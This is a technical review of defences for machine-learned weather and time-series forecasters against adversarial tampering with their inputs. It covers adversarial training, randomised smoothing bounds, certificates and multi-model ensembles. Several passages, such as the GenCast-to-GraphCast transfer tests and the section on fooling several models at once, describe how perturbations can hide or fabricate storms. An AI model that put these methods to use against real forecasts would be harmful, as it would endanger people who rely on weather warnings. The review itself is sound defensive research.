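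Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack*, studied a task closer to weather forecasting. They trained seven types of small network to predict the next hourly temperature, humidity or wind speed in a city from the previous 23 values. They also used six-hourly records of hurricane intensity. For adversarial training, they combined perturbed and original data, unlike the wind power researchers, who used only perturbed examples.

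They compared training on a single-step attack, which makes one large move in the harmful direction, with training on an attack that takes five smaller steps. Here are the single-step results for an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with errors measured on a scaled version of each variable.

| Variable | No attack | Attack, ordinary training | Attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
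| Temperature | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Wind speed | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Humidity | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Hurricane intensity | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Adversarial training worked for temperature forecasts but hardly at all for hurricane forecasts. Even the temperature results may overstate the protection, because Galib and Bashyal appear to have designed the test perturbations against the original model and reused them on the retrained one, whereas an adaptive attacker would have searched for new ones. They also did not report the retrained model's error on untampered data.

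The comparison of attacks is also hard to interpret. On electricity consumption, the single-step attack raised the LSTM's error to 0.26, while one of the five-step attacks raised it to only 0.09. With the same budget, a careful search over several steps should do at least as well as a single step, so the five-step attacks were probably badly tuned. Training a model on badly tuned attacks does little to protect it against stronger ones.

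### Large pretrained models

Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on data from many fields that can forecast a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models and found them all vulnerable to some degree. They did not test adversarial training but proposed it for future work.

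Adversarial training would be harder to apply to a foundation model than to a wind power model. Users normally run a foundation model with its weights fixed, so the original developer would have to do the training without knowing what the model will forecast. A limit on perturbation size that is sensible for road traffic may be far too large for temperature, where small changes carry information.

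Global weather models have not been adversarially trained. Imgrund and colleagues left this to future work, and Arif and colleagues did not test any defence on FourCastNet. The noise used in GenCast's ordinary training is not a substitute, because it is not added to the two preceding states, which an attacker would alter.

### What it would cost for a global weather model

Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training of a leading weather model to require too much computation to be practical or to make the model less accurate. A rough count of the computation can test the first expectation.

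Their attack on GenCast updates the perturbation 50 times. Each update requires a forecast of four 12-hour steps, with two rounds of noise removal per step, so each example takes 50 × 4 × 2 = 400 passes through the network. GenCast's ordinary training takes one pass per example because it covers a single round of noise removal at a time.

How much longer adversarial training takes than ordinary training depends on the programming. Calculating how the loss responds to the inputs takes roughly as long as running the network, and calculating how it responds to the weights takes about as long again. The attack needs only the first calculation, while training needs both. Adversarial training would therefore take about 270 times as long as ordinary training if the computer can keep all intermediate results in memory, or about 400 times as long if it has to calculate them twice. A training run that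 normally takes a week would take between five and eight years on the same hardware.

But a developer does not have to reproduce the whole attack for every example. The table gives the approximate compute required for some alternatives, assuming all passes take the same amount.

| Method | Attack passes per attacked example | Total cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack on every example | 400 | 401 |
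| Ten improvements instead of 50 | 80 | 81 |
| One improvement, two-day forecast | 8 | 9 |
| One improvement, one 12-hour step, one round of noise removal | 1 | 2 |
| Full attack during the last 1% of training only | 400 | 5 |

Searching for a perturbation on a coarser grid, then interpolating it to the fine grid for training, would save more computation. A quarter-degree grid has about 16 times as many points as a one-degree grid. If computation grows in proportion to the number of points, 400 passes on the coarse grid take as much computation as 25 on the fine one.

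Liu and colleagues' generator could also reduce the computation needed, because once it has learned which perturbations degrade the forecast, it can produce new ones without a long search. A weather version would need a separate large network to generate perturbations for the whole globe, but training might take a few times as much computation as ordinary training instead of hundreds of times as much.

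Each reduction in computation weakens the training in some way. Using a single round of noise removal, for instance, weakens the attack on rain far more than the attack on temperature, which keeps 72% of its effect. A model trained on the attack that needs the least computation might therefore remain vulnerable to attacks that produce false forecasts of rainstorms. In image recognition, some models trained on single-step attacks withstand those attacks almost perfectly but fail against multi-step attacks.

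The coarse grid also cannot represent the finest patterns of a quarter-degree model, where *FABLE* places most of its changes to conceal them. Training on coarse perturbations might still block the more accurate attacks but not the better-hidden ones.

Fine-tuning an already trained model seems the most practical option. Imgrund and colleagues' main experiment covered 1,500 combinations of place, weather variable and noise level, which took about 600,000 passes on one server with four graphics processors. Generating 1,500 adversarial training examples would take the same amount of searching. A university group could therefore fine-tune the one-degree version of GenCast on a few thousand such examples and then attack it again, though nobody knows whether so few would be enough.

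Adversarial training is still possible even though running the full attack on every training example would take too much compute. The loss of accuracy may be the bigger obstacle. If a global model's error on untampered data rose by a fifth, as the German wind power model's did, it could lose its advantage over physics-based forecasts. A tighter limit on the perturbations used in training, or mixing in clean examples, might reduce this loss, but that would have to be tested on a weather model.

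### Robustness as a development target

Imgrund and colleagues recommend that developers test every new weather model against attacks like theirs and treat robustness as a goal alongside accuracy. A natural measure of robustness is the amount of noise an attacker needs to produce a false forecast of extreme weather. Developers could publish this number with the usual accuracy scores so that buyers and forecasting centres can use it to compare models.

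Even a partial improvement in robustness would help, because attacks that need more noise are easier to detect. The ideal variance test from the previous section uses five million independent values and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, with the noise level treated as an increase in total variance. If adversarial training tripled the noise needed to make GenCast forecast a false wind or temperature extreme, from 0.08% to 0.24%, the test's detection rate would rise from about 3% to about 76%. A real test would perform much worse, but any increase in the required noise would still improve its detection rate.

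Testing can also help before adversarial training, since models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. Zhang and colleagues tested two foundation models on untampered electricity data and measured errors of 0.27 for TimesFM and 0.28 for UniTS. An attack using the models' gradients, which measure how the forecast responds to each input value, raised TimesFM's error to about 28 times its original level and raised UniTS's error by 18%.

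Zhang and colleagues suspect that UniTS is more robust because it learned several tasks at once, but they did not test this separately. They also found that larger models and models given a longer history tended to be more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks. In one test, extending the input from 128 to 512 values increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. Developers who choose a larger model or a longer history because it scores better on clean data may unknowingly make their forecasts less robust.

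### Attacks the model did not train on

Adversarial training prepares a model for the perturbations that the inner search finds, but an attacker may search differently. Liu and colleagues trained against the probabilistic attack and tested against both versions, so their data allow a direct comparison. These are the reductions in loss, relative to ordinary training, when the attacker could alter up to nine series.

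| Data | Probabilistic attack (used in training) | Deterministic attack (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 53% | 57% |
| Wikipedia visits | 66% | 65% |
| Taxi rides | 40% | 13% |
| Electricity | 37% | 9% |

For traffic and Wikipedia visits, the protection carried over completely to the unfamiliar attack, but for taxi rides and electricity, most of it disappeared, even though both attacks had the same goal and altered the same kind of data. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the results for the familiar attack.

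Training the German wind power model only on untargeted attacks also made it far more robust to semi-targeted ones. But the detailed scores show that the untargeted attack missed some of the most harmful perturbations. The researchers scored each forecast by how much its error grew under attack. The hardened model scored 0.82 on average against the untargeted attack, which corresponds to about 20% more error, but only 0.61, or about 50% more error, when the attacker tried to push the forecast above three quarters of capacity.

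Another attack with the same budget did more damage than the untargeted search, so the search did not always find the worst perturbation, and the hardened model's error of 7.77% under attack underestimates the worst case. The gap between the two attacks was much smaller for the ordinary model, with scores of 0.05 and 0.03. Training may have worked partly by making harmful perturbations harder for the search used in training to find, rather than by removing them.

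Gradient-based searches can miss more damaging attacks on some models, even those without adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues attacked TimeMoE, a foundation model that sends each input through a selection of smaller networks. On solar power data, a gradient-based attack raised TimeMoE's error by 65%, while an attack that used only the model's inputs and outputs raised it by 143%. The researchers suspect that switching between the smaller networks disrupts the gradients.

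## Randomised smoothing and guaranteed bounds

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing gives a mathematical limit on how far any perturbation of a given size can move the forecast, however the attacker found it. The limit can be tight enough to use when a forecaster has few inputs, but a useful limit for a global weather model would need so much added noise that it would hide the weather patterns in the input data.

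### How smoothing works

A program makes many copies of the input and adds fresh random noise to each, usually Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ for every value. It runs the unchanged forecaster on each copy, and can then average the outputs into one forecast or treat them together as a probability distribution.

The smoothed forecast depends on a cloud of noisy inputs centred on the measured one. An attacker who alters the measurements moves the centre of the cloud. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the forecaster receives much the same mixture of inputs as before. Many attacks exploit an odd response to one particular input, but that response has little influence on the smoothed forecast because few of the noisy inputs fall near it.

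Averaging forecasts over noisy inputs reduces the shift caused by an attack only where the model responds irregularly to changes about the size of the noise. If the forecast is a weighted sum of the inputs, the noise cancels out and the average equals the original forecast, so an attack shifts it exactly as far as before. Pooling does limit the change in probabilities, but only because the noise has widened the forecast.

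Unlike smoothing, training on noisy data changes the model's weights. The trained model then makes a single forecast without adding noise to the input. This may make the model less sensitive, but it comes with no guarantee. Smoothing adds noise every time the model runs, so it works with an existing model but multiplies the computation. Developers often combine the two, because smoothing tends to work poorly when the underlying model cannot handle noisy inputs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains this problem for classifiers.

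### The theorem

Liu and colleagues, whose attack on related series appeared in the previous section, proved a limit for forecasts of several series at once:

sup over r of |G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ (√d / σ) · ‖δ‖

Here r is a list of thresholds, one for each predicted value. G(r) is the probability, according to the smoothed forecast, that every value stays at or below its threshold. G_δ(r) is the same probability after the attacker adds the perturbation δ to the input. "Sup over r" means the largest gap between these two probabilities over all choices of thresholds. The size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. The number of series is d. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1 or more gives no information.

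G(r) is an average of the original forecaster's probabilities over the noise cloud. In the proof, Liu and colleagues slide the cloud from its old centre to its new one and add up the changes in this average along the way. Since a probability is never larger than 1, the total change is at most the average of |δ·ε| divided by σ. Here ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and δ·ε is the sum of the products of matching entries in δ and ε.

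The factor √d enters only in the last step, which replaces |δ·ε| with the size of δ times the typical length of ε. This makes the bound looser than necessary, because ε points in a random direction and only its component along δ matters. The average of |δ·ε| is about 0.8‖δ‖ in any number of dimensions. Subtracting one half from every probability leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged and halves the bound. The change in probability is therefore at most about 0.4‖δ‖/σ.

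An earlier result for single series also has no such factor. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, measured how far the forecast's quantiles move on average. For very small perturbations, they proved that this distance divided by ‖δ‖ is at most

(1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ its cumulative distribution. If the smoothed forecast is itself bell-shaped with standard deviation s, the integral equals s, and the quantiles move by at most about s‖δ‖/σ. This limit is in the units of the forecast, such as degrees or megawatts, which may be easier to use than a change in probability.

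Liu and colleagues point out that their theorem holds for perturbations of any size, while the formula above holds only for vanishingly small ones. But Yoon and colleagues proved a limit for larger perturbations, with a constant that depends on the noise and on how rarely the forecaster predicts very large values. Their appendix also includes a result from work on classifiers that gives a tighter limit for rare events. If p is the smoothed probability of an event, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ.

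### Two worked examples

Suppose an electricity forecaster uses the latest reading from each of four series, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The smoothing noise is 0.5, and an attacker moves each reading by 0.025, so the perturbation has size √4 × 0.025 = 0.05. The theorem limits the change in probability to (2/0.5) × 0.05 = 0.2. If the original forecast gives a 30% chance that demand stays below some level, the altered one must give between 10% and 50%. The sharper bound narrows this to between 26% and 34%, a range that a grid operator could use.

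If an attacker shifts each of the five million values in a weather analysis by 0.001 of its standard deviation, no single change would be noticeable, but the perturbation has size 0.001 × √5,000,000, or about 2.2. The table compares the two cases, with smoothing noise of 0.1 for the weather analysis.

| | Four readings | Weather analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of perturbation | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Smoothing noise σ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
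| Liu and colleagues' bound | 0.2 | 50,000 |
| Same bound with √d set to 1 | 0.1 | 22 |
| Sharper bound, 0.4‖δ‖/σ | 0.04 | 9 |

All three bounds for the weather analysis are far above 1, so the attacker could in principle change any probability from almost 0 to almost 1.

More noise would tighten the limit, but keeping the change below 10 percentage points would require a σ of about 9, nine times the natural variation of the weather. The rule for rare events requires less noise. If a weather service prepares for a heatwave once the probability exceeds 5%, and the untouched forecast gives 1%, noise of about 3.3 standard deviations would guarantee that the attack cannot trigger preparations.

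Forecasters cannot work with nearly that much noise. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) added independent Gaussian noise to every value in the model's starting state and ran it 30 times at each noise level. The predicted track stayed accurate with noise of up to 0.1 standard deviations and got worse from 0.2 upwards. The two guarantees above would need roughly 30 and 90 times as much noise as the model tolerated.

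A different kind of noise would not solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) considers attackers who may change every input value by up to a fixed amount, and proves that any noise that protects all possible classifiers must grow in proportion to that amount times √d. In the weather example this product is again 2.2 standard deviations, before multiplying by a constant that depends on how decisive the classifier is.

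Reducing the number of inputs is easier than changing the mathematics. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) obtains guarantees for large inputs by smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces. If a weather model took only 5,000 regional averages as input, shifting each by 0.001 standard deviations would produce a perturbation of size 0.07. With noise of 0.1, the sharper bound would be 0.28. But such a model would lack the detail needed to forecast most storms.

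### Protection in experiments

Smoothing may still help against attacks too large for the guarantee. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker could change a past value by at least half its size. Changing all 96 past values of one series by this much gives a relative perturbation of at least 4.9. The smoothing noise was 10% of each value, so even the sharper bound is about 20.

The smoothed model was also trained on noisy data, so the fair comparison is with a model trained the same way but not smoothed. The table shows selected losses, where lower is better.

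| Data and attack | Series the attacker may alter | No defence | Noisy training | Noisy training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, deterministic | 9 | 0.4635 | 0.4058 | 0.4240 |
| Traffic, probabilistic | 5 | 0.2719 | 0.3026 | 0.3003 |
| Electricity, deterministic | 9 | 0.8282 | 0.8412 | 0.8327 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 1 | 0.4364 | 0.5923 | 0.5940 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 3 | 0.7245 | 0.5738 | 0.4581 |
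| Taxi rides, deterministic | 9 | 2.5605 | 2.5525 | 2.5422 |
| Wikipedia visits, probabilistic | 9 | 0.8463 | 0.5140 | 0.2745 |

The experiments cover 40 combinations of data, attack and number of altered series, not counting one extra traffic test. The smoothed model did worse than the undefended one in nine of the 40. Compared with noisy training alone, smoothing lowered the loss in 24 cases, raised it in 15 and made no difference in one. Many of the differences are much smaller than the reported spread, so the results show little benefit from smoothing itself, apart from a few large gains such as the one on Wikipedia visits.

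On the electricity data, raising the noise from 10% to 30% helped against the deterministic attack only when the attack could alter five or more series. With nine series, the loss fell from 0.8327 to 0.7335, slightly lower than with adversarial training. With one or three series, the extra noise increased the loss. The loss without an attack also rose, from 0.2176 to 0.3053, which is worse than the undefended model's 0.2853.

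Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in single series, including exchange rates and traffic. Training with noise strongly reduced the error at every attack strength. Smoothing an ordinary model usually helped against moderate and strong attacks but sometimes made forecasts slightly worse under weak ones. They also tested a single false observation at the end of a series, between a tenth and ten times the true value. Here they added noise to the newest values and to the model's own predictions as it stepped forward, which often kept the forecast more consistent when the false value was far from the truth.

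The type of noise can matter as much as the amount. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) smoothed two models that predict where vehicles will go, using 20 noisy copies of the input data. They added noise either to a vehicle's past positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration. Adding noise to the control inputs gives paths that a vehicle could drive.

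On roundabouts, an attack limited to 0.25 metres raised the average error of one model, Trajectron++, from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Position noise reduced the error under attack to 1.41 metres but raised the error without an attack to 0.34 metres. If the model had also trained with control noise, using that noise reduced the error under attack to 0.49 metres, while the error without an attack was 0.38 metres. Without that training, the largest amount of control noise doubled the error under attack compared with no defence.

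For the other model, ADAPT, position noise on the same roundabouts raised the error without an attack from 0.54 to 1.50 metres, a larger increase than the attack caused. Control noise slightly improved the forecasts with and without an attack. Weather models may likewise lose less accuracy with noise that preserves the links between wind, pressure and temperature than with independent noise at every grid point. Schumann and colleagues do not make clear whether the attacks targeted the smoothed models, so an attack adapted to the smoothing might do more damage.

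### Other guarantees

Newer certificates use more information about the model. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, calculate how large a perturbation must be before the average forecast can move by more than a chosen tolerance t. If C is the variance of the outputs across the noisy copies, every perturbation smaller than

R = σ √(ln(1 + t²/C))

is safe. For a tolerance equal to the spread of the outputs, R is 0.83σ. With noise of 0.1 on a five-million-value analysis, an attacker would exceed this by moving every value by 0.00004 standard deviations.

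Zhang and Frank obtain larger safe sizes by also measuring how steeply the smoothed forecast responds to its input. For a network that estimates the rotation of a handwritten digit from 784 pixels, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, the average safe size was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for the best earlier method. In a separate check, attacks typically had to be about 3.4 times the certified size to succeed, so the certificates were generally conservative. But two of the 100 certificates failed, because the program estimates the variance and steepness from a limited number of noisy copies.

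A certificate can also cover a yes-or-no question. *TrajRS* (2026) certifies whether a pedestrian's predicted path stays within a safe distance of the true one. Because this requires the true path, it can help developers compare models on past data but cannot certify a forecast at the time someone has to act on it.

Other methods limit the forecaster's sensitivity directly. A model has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the size of the change in its input. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers is the simplest way to calculate L, but it usually gives far too large a number. Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) note in *LipSSM* that enforcing a limit layer by layer also restricts what the network can learn. Their design for networks that process long sequences gets a tighter limit by passing information between layers.

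Repeated forecast steps make the problem worse. If one 12-hour step has a constant of 1.5, the guaranteed limit is about 5 after two days and 190,000 after 15 days. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) calculates tighter limits for recurrent networks but acknowledges that long horizons remain difficult. A very low constant would be undesirable anyway, because an accurate model has to respond to small real differences. Even a constant of 1 would let the weather perturbation of size 2.2 move the forecast at a single point by 2.2 standard deviations.

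Some guarantees cover only part of the input. *PA-RNet* (2025) combines time series with text and proves a Lipschitz bound for changes to the text while the numerical series stays fixed, so the bound does not cover altered measurements.

A forecaster can widen the forecast's uncertainty range to allow for an attack, instead of trying to keep the forecast itself stable. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from past errors, so that it contains the truth in, say, 90% of cases. An attack can make the range contain the truth less often. Robust versions calculate how much larger the errors could appear under any permitted perturbation and widen the range accordingly. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) does this with a Lipschitz limit, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) does it with a single noisy copy of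 each input. The second method also works for numerical forecasts.

With Gaussian noise, the rule for rare events gives how much wider the range must be. If the perturbation is half of σ, a range designed for 90% coverage might contain the truth only 78% of the time. Designing it for 96% coverage restores the 90% guarantee. In the weather example, the perturbation is 22 times σ, and the range would have to be so wide that no archive of past errors could determine its width.

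These methods also assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Seasons, climate change and upgrades to the forecasting system violate this assumption. A range that contains the true value on 90% of all days may still miss it on every day with a hurricane.

Imgrund and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no certifiably robust weather models were available, and none of these newer methods has changed that.

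### Do weather ensembles already smooth?

An ensemble whose members start from slightly different analyses closely resembles randomised smoothing. In both methods, the program perturbs the input, runs the model on each version and pools the results. A centre that runs such an ensemble may already get some protection without extra computation, but the guarantee is weak.

The smoothing perturbations represent uncertainty in the analysis, so they should be about as large as its natural error. Section 2 considered an attack that raises the variance of that error by 0.08%. This attack has size 63 relative to noise as large as the error. A defender who knew the attack's exact pattern would see a signal of the same strength, because both figures measure the distance between the two noise distributions. Smoothing can therefore guarantee protection only against attacks that even such a defender would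 struggle to detect. If the 0.08% refers instead to the standard deviation of the added noise, the size is 1.8, and the attack could still change a probability by up to about 63 percentage points.

Ensemble perturbations also follow weather patterns, so they are not independent across grid points. The guarantee then depends on how much noise there is in the direction of the attack, and it does not cover an attack in a direction without noise. With 50 members, an estimated probability of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points from sampling alone. Zhang and Frank used 5,000 noisy copies for their comparisons with earlier methods.

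GenCast's internal noise is no substitute, because it leaves the altered starting states as they are.

Nobody appears to have tested an ensemble with perturbed analyses against an attack designed for it. Experiments with random noise cannot show whether the ensemble would withstand such an attack, because a model may filter out the noise and still respond to the attack. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) shows how strong this filtering can be. Aurora, Microsoft's weather model, started from a picture of a cat and within about 50 steps produced weather that was realistic for the season, though not necessarily an accurate forecast.

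### What smoothing does to extremes

Averaging the forecasts made from noisy copies of the input weakens storms. Suppose 20 of 50 forecasts show a hurricane over a city, with winds of 40 metres per second, while the other 30 show it elsewhere, with winds of 10 metres per second in the city. The average is 22 metres per second, which none of the forecasts showed. Pooling the forecasts preserves the 40% chance of a hurricane, so it suits warnings better. Some smoothing methods discard the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, which could remove the ones that show a rare storm.

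Pooling the forecasts cannot recover a storm that the noise has removed from each of them. FourCastNetv2 tended to predict more common pressure values as the noise increased. It also underestimated Hurricane Florence's intensity at every noise level, but it did so even with no added noise, so smoothing would not be the only cause.

The guarantee also conflicts with forecasting extremes, however the program combines the outputs. It limits how much the forecasts from any two similar inputs can differ, whether the inputs differ because of tampering or because of the weather. If an attacker can't turn a calm forecast into a hurricane forecast with a perturbation of size 2.2, then a real difference of the same size can't do so either, even when it is the first sign of a hurricane.

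## Ensembles of machine-learned models

Randomised smoothing runs one model on many noisy inputs. A forecasting centre can also run several models on the same input and compare or combine their forecasts, in the hope that a perturbation designed for one model will not affect the others. All the models still receive the tampered analysis, so this helps only if they respond to it differently. In what appears to be the only published test between two global weather models, an attack designed for one kept about half of its effect on the other.

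### What differs between the members

GenCast's members share one set of weights and differ only in their random noise. Imgrund and colleagues steered the median of five such members using a search that drew fresh noise for each of its 50 updates, which favours perturbations that work regardless of the noise. Such an ensemble can reveal a perturbation that works only with certain noise, but close agreement between its members is not evidence that the analysis is genuine. The same is true of Monte Carlo dropout, which makes members differ by switching off random parts of the network during the forecast.

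Members can also start from different analyses. Centres make these by adding perturbations to a central analysis or by repeating the assimilation with slightly altered observations. With both methods, a false observation reaches every member. The members also tend to stay close together, because a network without built-in randomness turns similar inputs into nearly identical forecasts (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*). If a false storm depended on a delicate pattern in the input, the added noise might destroy that pattern in some members and split the forecasts into those with the storm and those without it, but forecasts of real storms also split this way.

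Random perturbations rarely produce the forecasts that a deliberate search can find. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for a starting state that would send Hurricane Fiona of 2022 into the east coast of the United States instead of Canada. They used NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional equation solver with learned corrections. They found such a state, but none of 1,000 random perturbations of similar size came close to the same result. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) reports that optimisation produced a heatwave 3.7°C hotter than the extremes of a 75-member ensemble.

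An ensemble started from an untampered analysis would show that a false storm was far outside the expected range, but the centre has no such analysis for that time. It does have forecasts for the same date made before the tampering began. A storm that suddenly appeared in the latest run would look suspicious, so a careful attacker would build it up over several runs.

A third kind of ensemble varies the weights. Adamov and colleagues multiply each weight by a different random factor close to 1. When they did this throughout the network, variations of 1 to 3% gave the best forecasts. Such small variations probably do little against an attack. If a forecast were a weighted sum of 10,000 equally important inputs, varying the weights by 1% would change the effect of an optimised perturbation by only about 0.01%, because the variations largely cancel. A deep network compounds the variations from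 layer to layer, so the ensemble's members would differ more than that, but they would still be very similar.

Separately trained models are the most likely to have different weaknesses, but some share more of their training than others. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) fine-tunes three copies of one trained network, using different random seeds and learning rates, and generates 17 members from each copy through dropout. Using one copy instead of three worsened the forecast score by only 0.8%, which suggests that the copies are very similar. Networks trained from scratch should differ more, and networks with different designs should differ even more.

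Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to training several models. Training Sonny-ENS took the equivalent of 2.7 days on one A40 graphics processor, while training GenCast took 160 processor-days on Google's newer chips. Sonny-ENS's probabilistic score was within 2.8% of GenCast's when both started from ERA5. A centre could train a dozen such networks separately.

### Mean, median and vote

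Suppose five models forecast wind speeds of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 metres per second for a city. The mean and the median are both 11. If an attack raises the second forecast from 10 to 40, the mean rises to 17 but the median only to 12. Changing one of the five forecasts by D changes the mean by D/5, however large D is, while the median stays within the range of the four untouched forecasts. But if the attack instead raises the three lowest forecasts by 30, the median rises to 39.

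The median gives this protection only if its five values come from five different models. In the GenCast attack, all five came from the same model, so a perturbation that moved one value usually moved the others.

Many users want a probability rather than a single value, and pooling the members to get one brings back part of the problem. If each of the five models supplies ten members, an attacker who makes all ten members of one model show a heatwave raises the pooled probability to 20%, even if no other model shows one. In the earlier example, preparing for a heatwave was worthwhile above 5%, so one compromised model is enough to cause a false alarm. Hiding a real heatwave is much harder, because the other four models can still produce a probability of up to 80%.

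A centre could instead issue a warning when at least *k* of its *n* models forecast the event. An attacker would then have to sway *k* models to fabricate an event that none of them forecast, or *n* − *k* + 1 to hide one that they all forecast. With five models and a threshold of three, either attack requires swaying three models. If the threshold is one, swaying a single model is enough to cause a false alarm, but hiding an event requires swaying all five. Raising the threshold makes events harder to fabricate but easier to hide, so the choice depends on whether a false alarm or a missed event would do more harm.

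Disagreement between models could also serve as an alarm, but good models often disagree without any attack. Five days into forecasts of Typhoon Hinnamnor in 2022, the average storm position was 112 kilometres from the true one in Sonny-ENS and 178 kilometres from it in a Google DeepMind ensemble, so the two average positions were between 66 and 290 kilometres apart. An attacker who moved a landfall by 150 kilometres in one of them would not have produced an unusual disagreement.

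### GenCast perturbations tested on GraphCast

The direct evidence comes from *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, in which Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera studied whether small changes to the real atmosphere could one day weaken rainstorms. They used GenCast to search for such changes, then ran GraphCast on the altered states. If only GenCast's forecast changed, the alteration probably exploited a quirk of that model.

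They took every rainfall over land in 2022 that exceeded the normal amount by about 67 millimetres in 12 hours, merged duplicates and kept the 219 events that GenCast predicted. For each event, they tried to remove the predicted rain from a surrounding box that extended two degrees in every direction. They compared Imgrund and colleagues' attack with their own method, which works within GenCast's noise removal. As GenCast generates a weather state, their method repeatedly nudges it towards a state that leads to less rain 12 hours later. The remaining rounds of noise removal pull the state back towards weather that is likely according to GenCast. The perturbation is the difference between the states generated with and without the nudges.

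The table shows how much of the rain disappeared from the target boxes in each model. The last column gives the share of grid points that had extreme rain in GraphCast's normal forecast but fell below the threshold.

| Perturbation | Rain removed in GenCast | Rain removed in GraphCast | Share of effect kept | Extreme points removed in GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues' attack | 95% | 48% | 50% | 81% |
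| Guided, strength 1,000 | 31% | 15% | 48% | 43% |
| Guided, strength 2,500 | 54% | 30% | 55% | 67% |
| Guided, strength 5,000 | 72% | 43% | 60% | 81% |
| Guided, strength 7,500 | 80% | 51% | 64% | 87% |
| Guided, strength 10,000 | 85% | 56% | 66% | 89% |

The attack had half as much effect on GraphCast as on GenCast, but it still hid most of the extreme rain. A forecaster who used GraphCast to check GenCast would often have found that neither model predicted an emergency.

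In the cases that Ueyama and colleagues mapped, the original attack reduced GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for India and Brazil, but not sufficiently for Japan. Their guided perturbations worked clearly in India and Brazil and partly in Japan, where a typhoon brought the rain. Forecasts of typhoon rain depend on the storm's detailed structure, which models represent differently even without an attack.

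The guided perturbations were smaller than the original attack's at every strength, and at the higher strengths they also transferred better. They were concentrated in the lower and middle atmosphere, where heavy rain forms, whereas the original attack made its largest changes higher up. An attacker could use the same guidance to get past a comparison between models. Comparing models works best against perturbations that exploit one model's artefacts and worst against those that produce a different but plausible atmosphere.

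The original attack disturbed GenCast's rain forecast outside the target box, across the rest of the globe. The disturbance in GraphCast was less than an eighth as large, so a defender who compared the two forecasts everywhere, not only where the storm should have been, might have noticed the attack. Guidance mostly removes this clue as well. Even at the highest strength, the guided attack disturbed the rest of GenCast's forecast only about a fifth as much as the original attack did.

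These results do not carry over directly to the attack described earlier. Ueyama and colleagues altered one of GenCast's two input states instead of both, changed only temperature and wind, and looked 12 hours ahead instead of two days. They also tried only to remove rain from the forecast, not to add it. Their description suggests that GraphCast received two states 12 hours apart, although its developers trained it on states six hours apart. If so, its inputs differed from its training data, which could have made the attack transfer better or worse.

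The noise budgets are also hard to compare. Ueyama and colleagues give theirs as 0.07 in normalised units, and Imgrund and colleagues give theirs as 0.25%. The two may be nearly the same, because if the unit is the standard deviation of the natural error, adding independent noise of 0.07 raises the total standard deviation by about 0.25%. This match would count against the reading favoured earlier, in which the percentage refers to the total variance.

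### Fooling several models at once

An attacker who knows that a centre compares models would design a perturbation for more than one of them. We can roughly estimate how much harder this is by assuming that small perturbations shift each forecast in proportion to their size. Each model then has one pattern of input changes that moves its forecast most for its size. A perturbation with model A's pattern moves an equally sensitive model B by a fraction *c* of its effect on A, where *c* is the cosine of the angle between the two patterns (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated).

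To move *k* models by the same amount, the attacker mixes their patterns. The mixture needs

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

times the noise variance that one model would need. Moving the median of five requires three models, so *k* is 3. Moving the mean by the full amount takes as much noise as moving all five models, so *k* is 5.

| Five models | Noise variance to move the median | Noise variance to move the mean |
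|---|---|---|
| Identical patterns (*c* = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the effect transfers (*c* = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Unrelated patterns (*c* = 0) | 3 | 5 |
| Unrelated patterns, one model ten times as sensitive | 2 | 0.24 |

If an ensemble's models are equally sensitive to tampered observations, the mean of their forecasts is harder to shift than the median. But one very sensitive model can make the mean easier to shift than the forecast of a single ordinary model. Attacks on the time-series models TimesFM and UniTS showed that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in sensitivity, so the median is the safer choice unless someone has tested every model in the ensemble.

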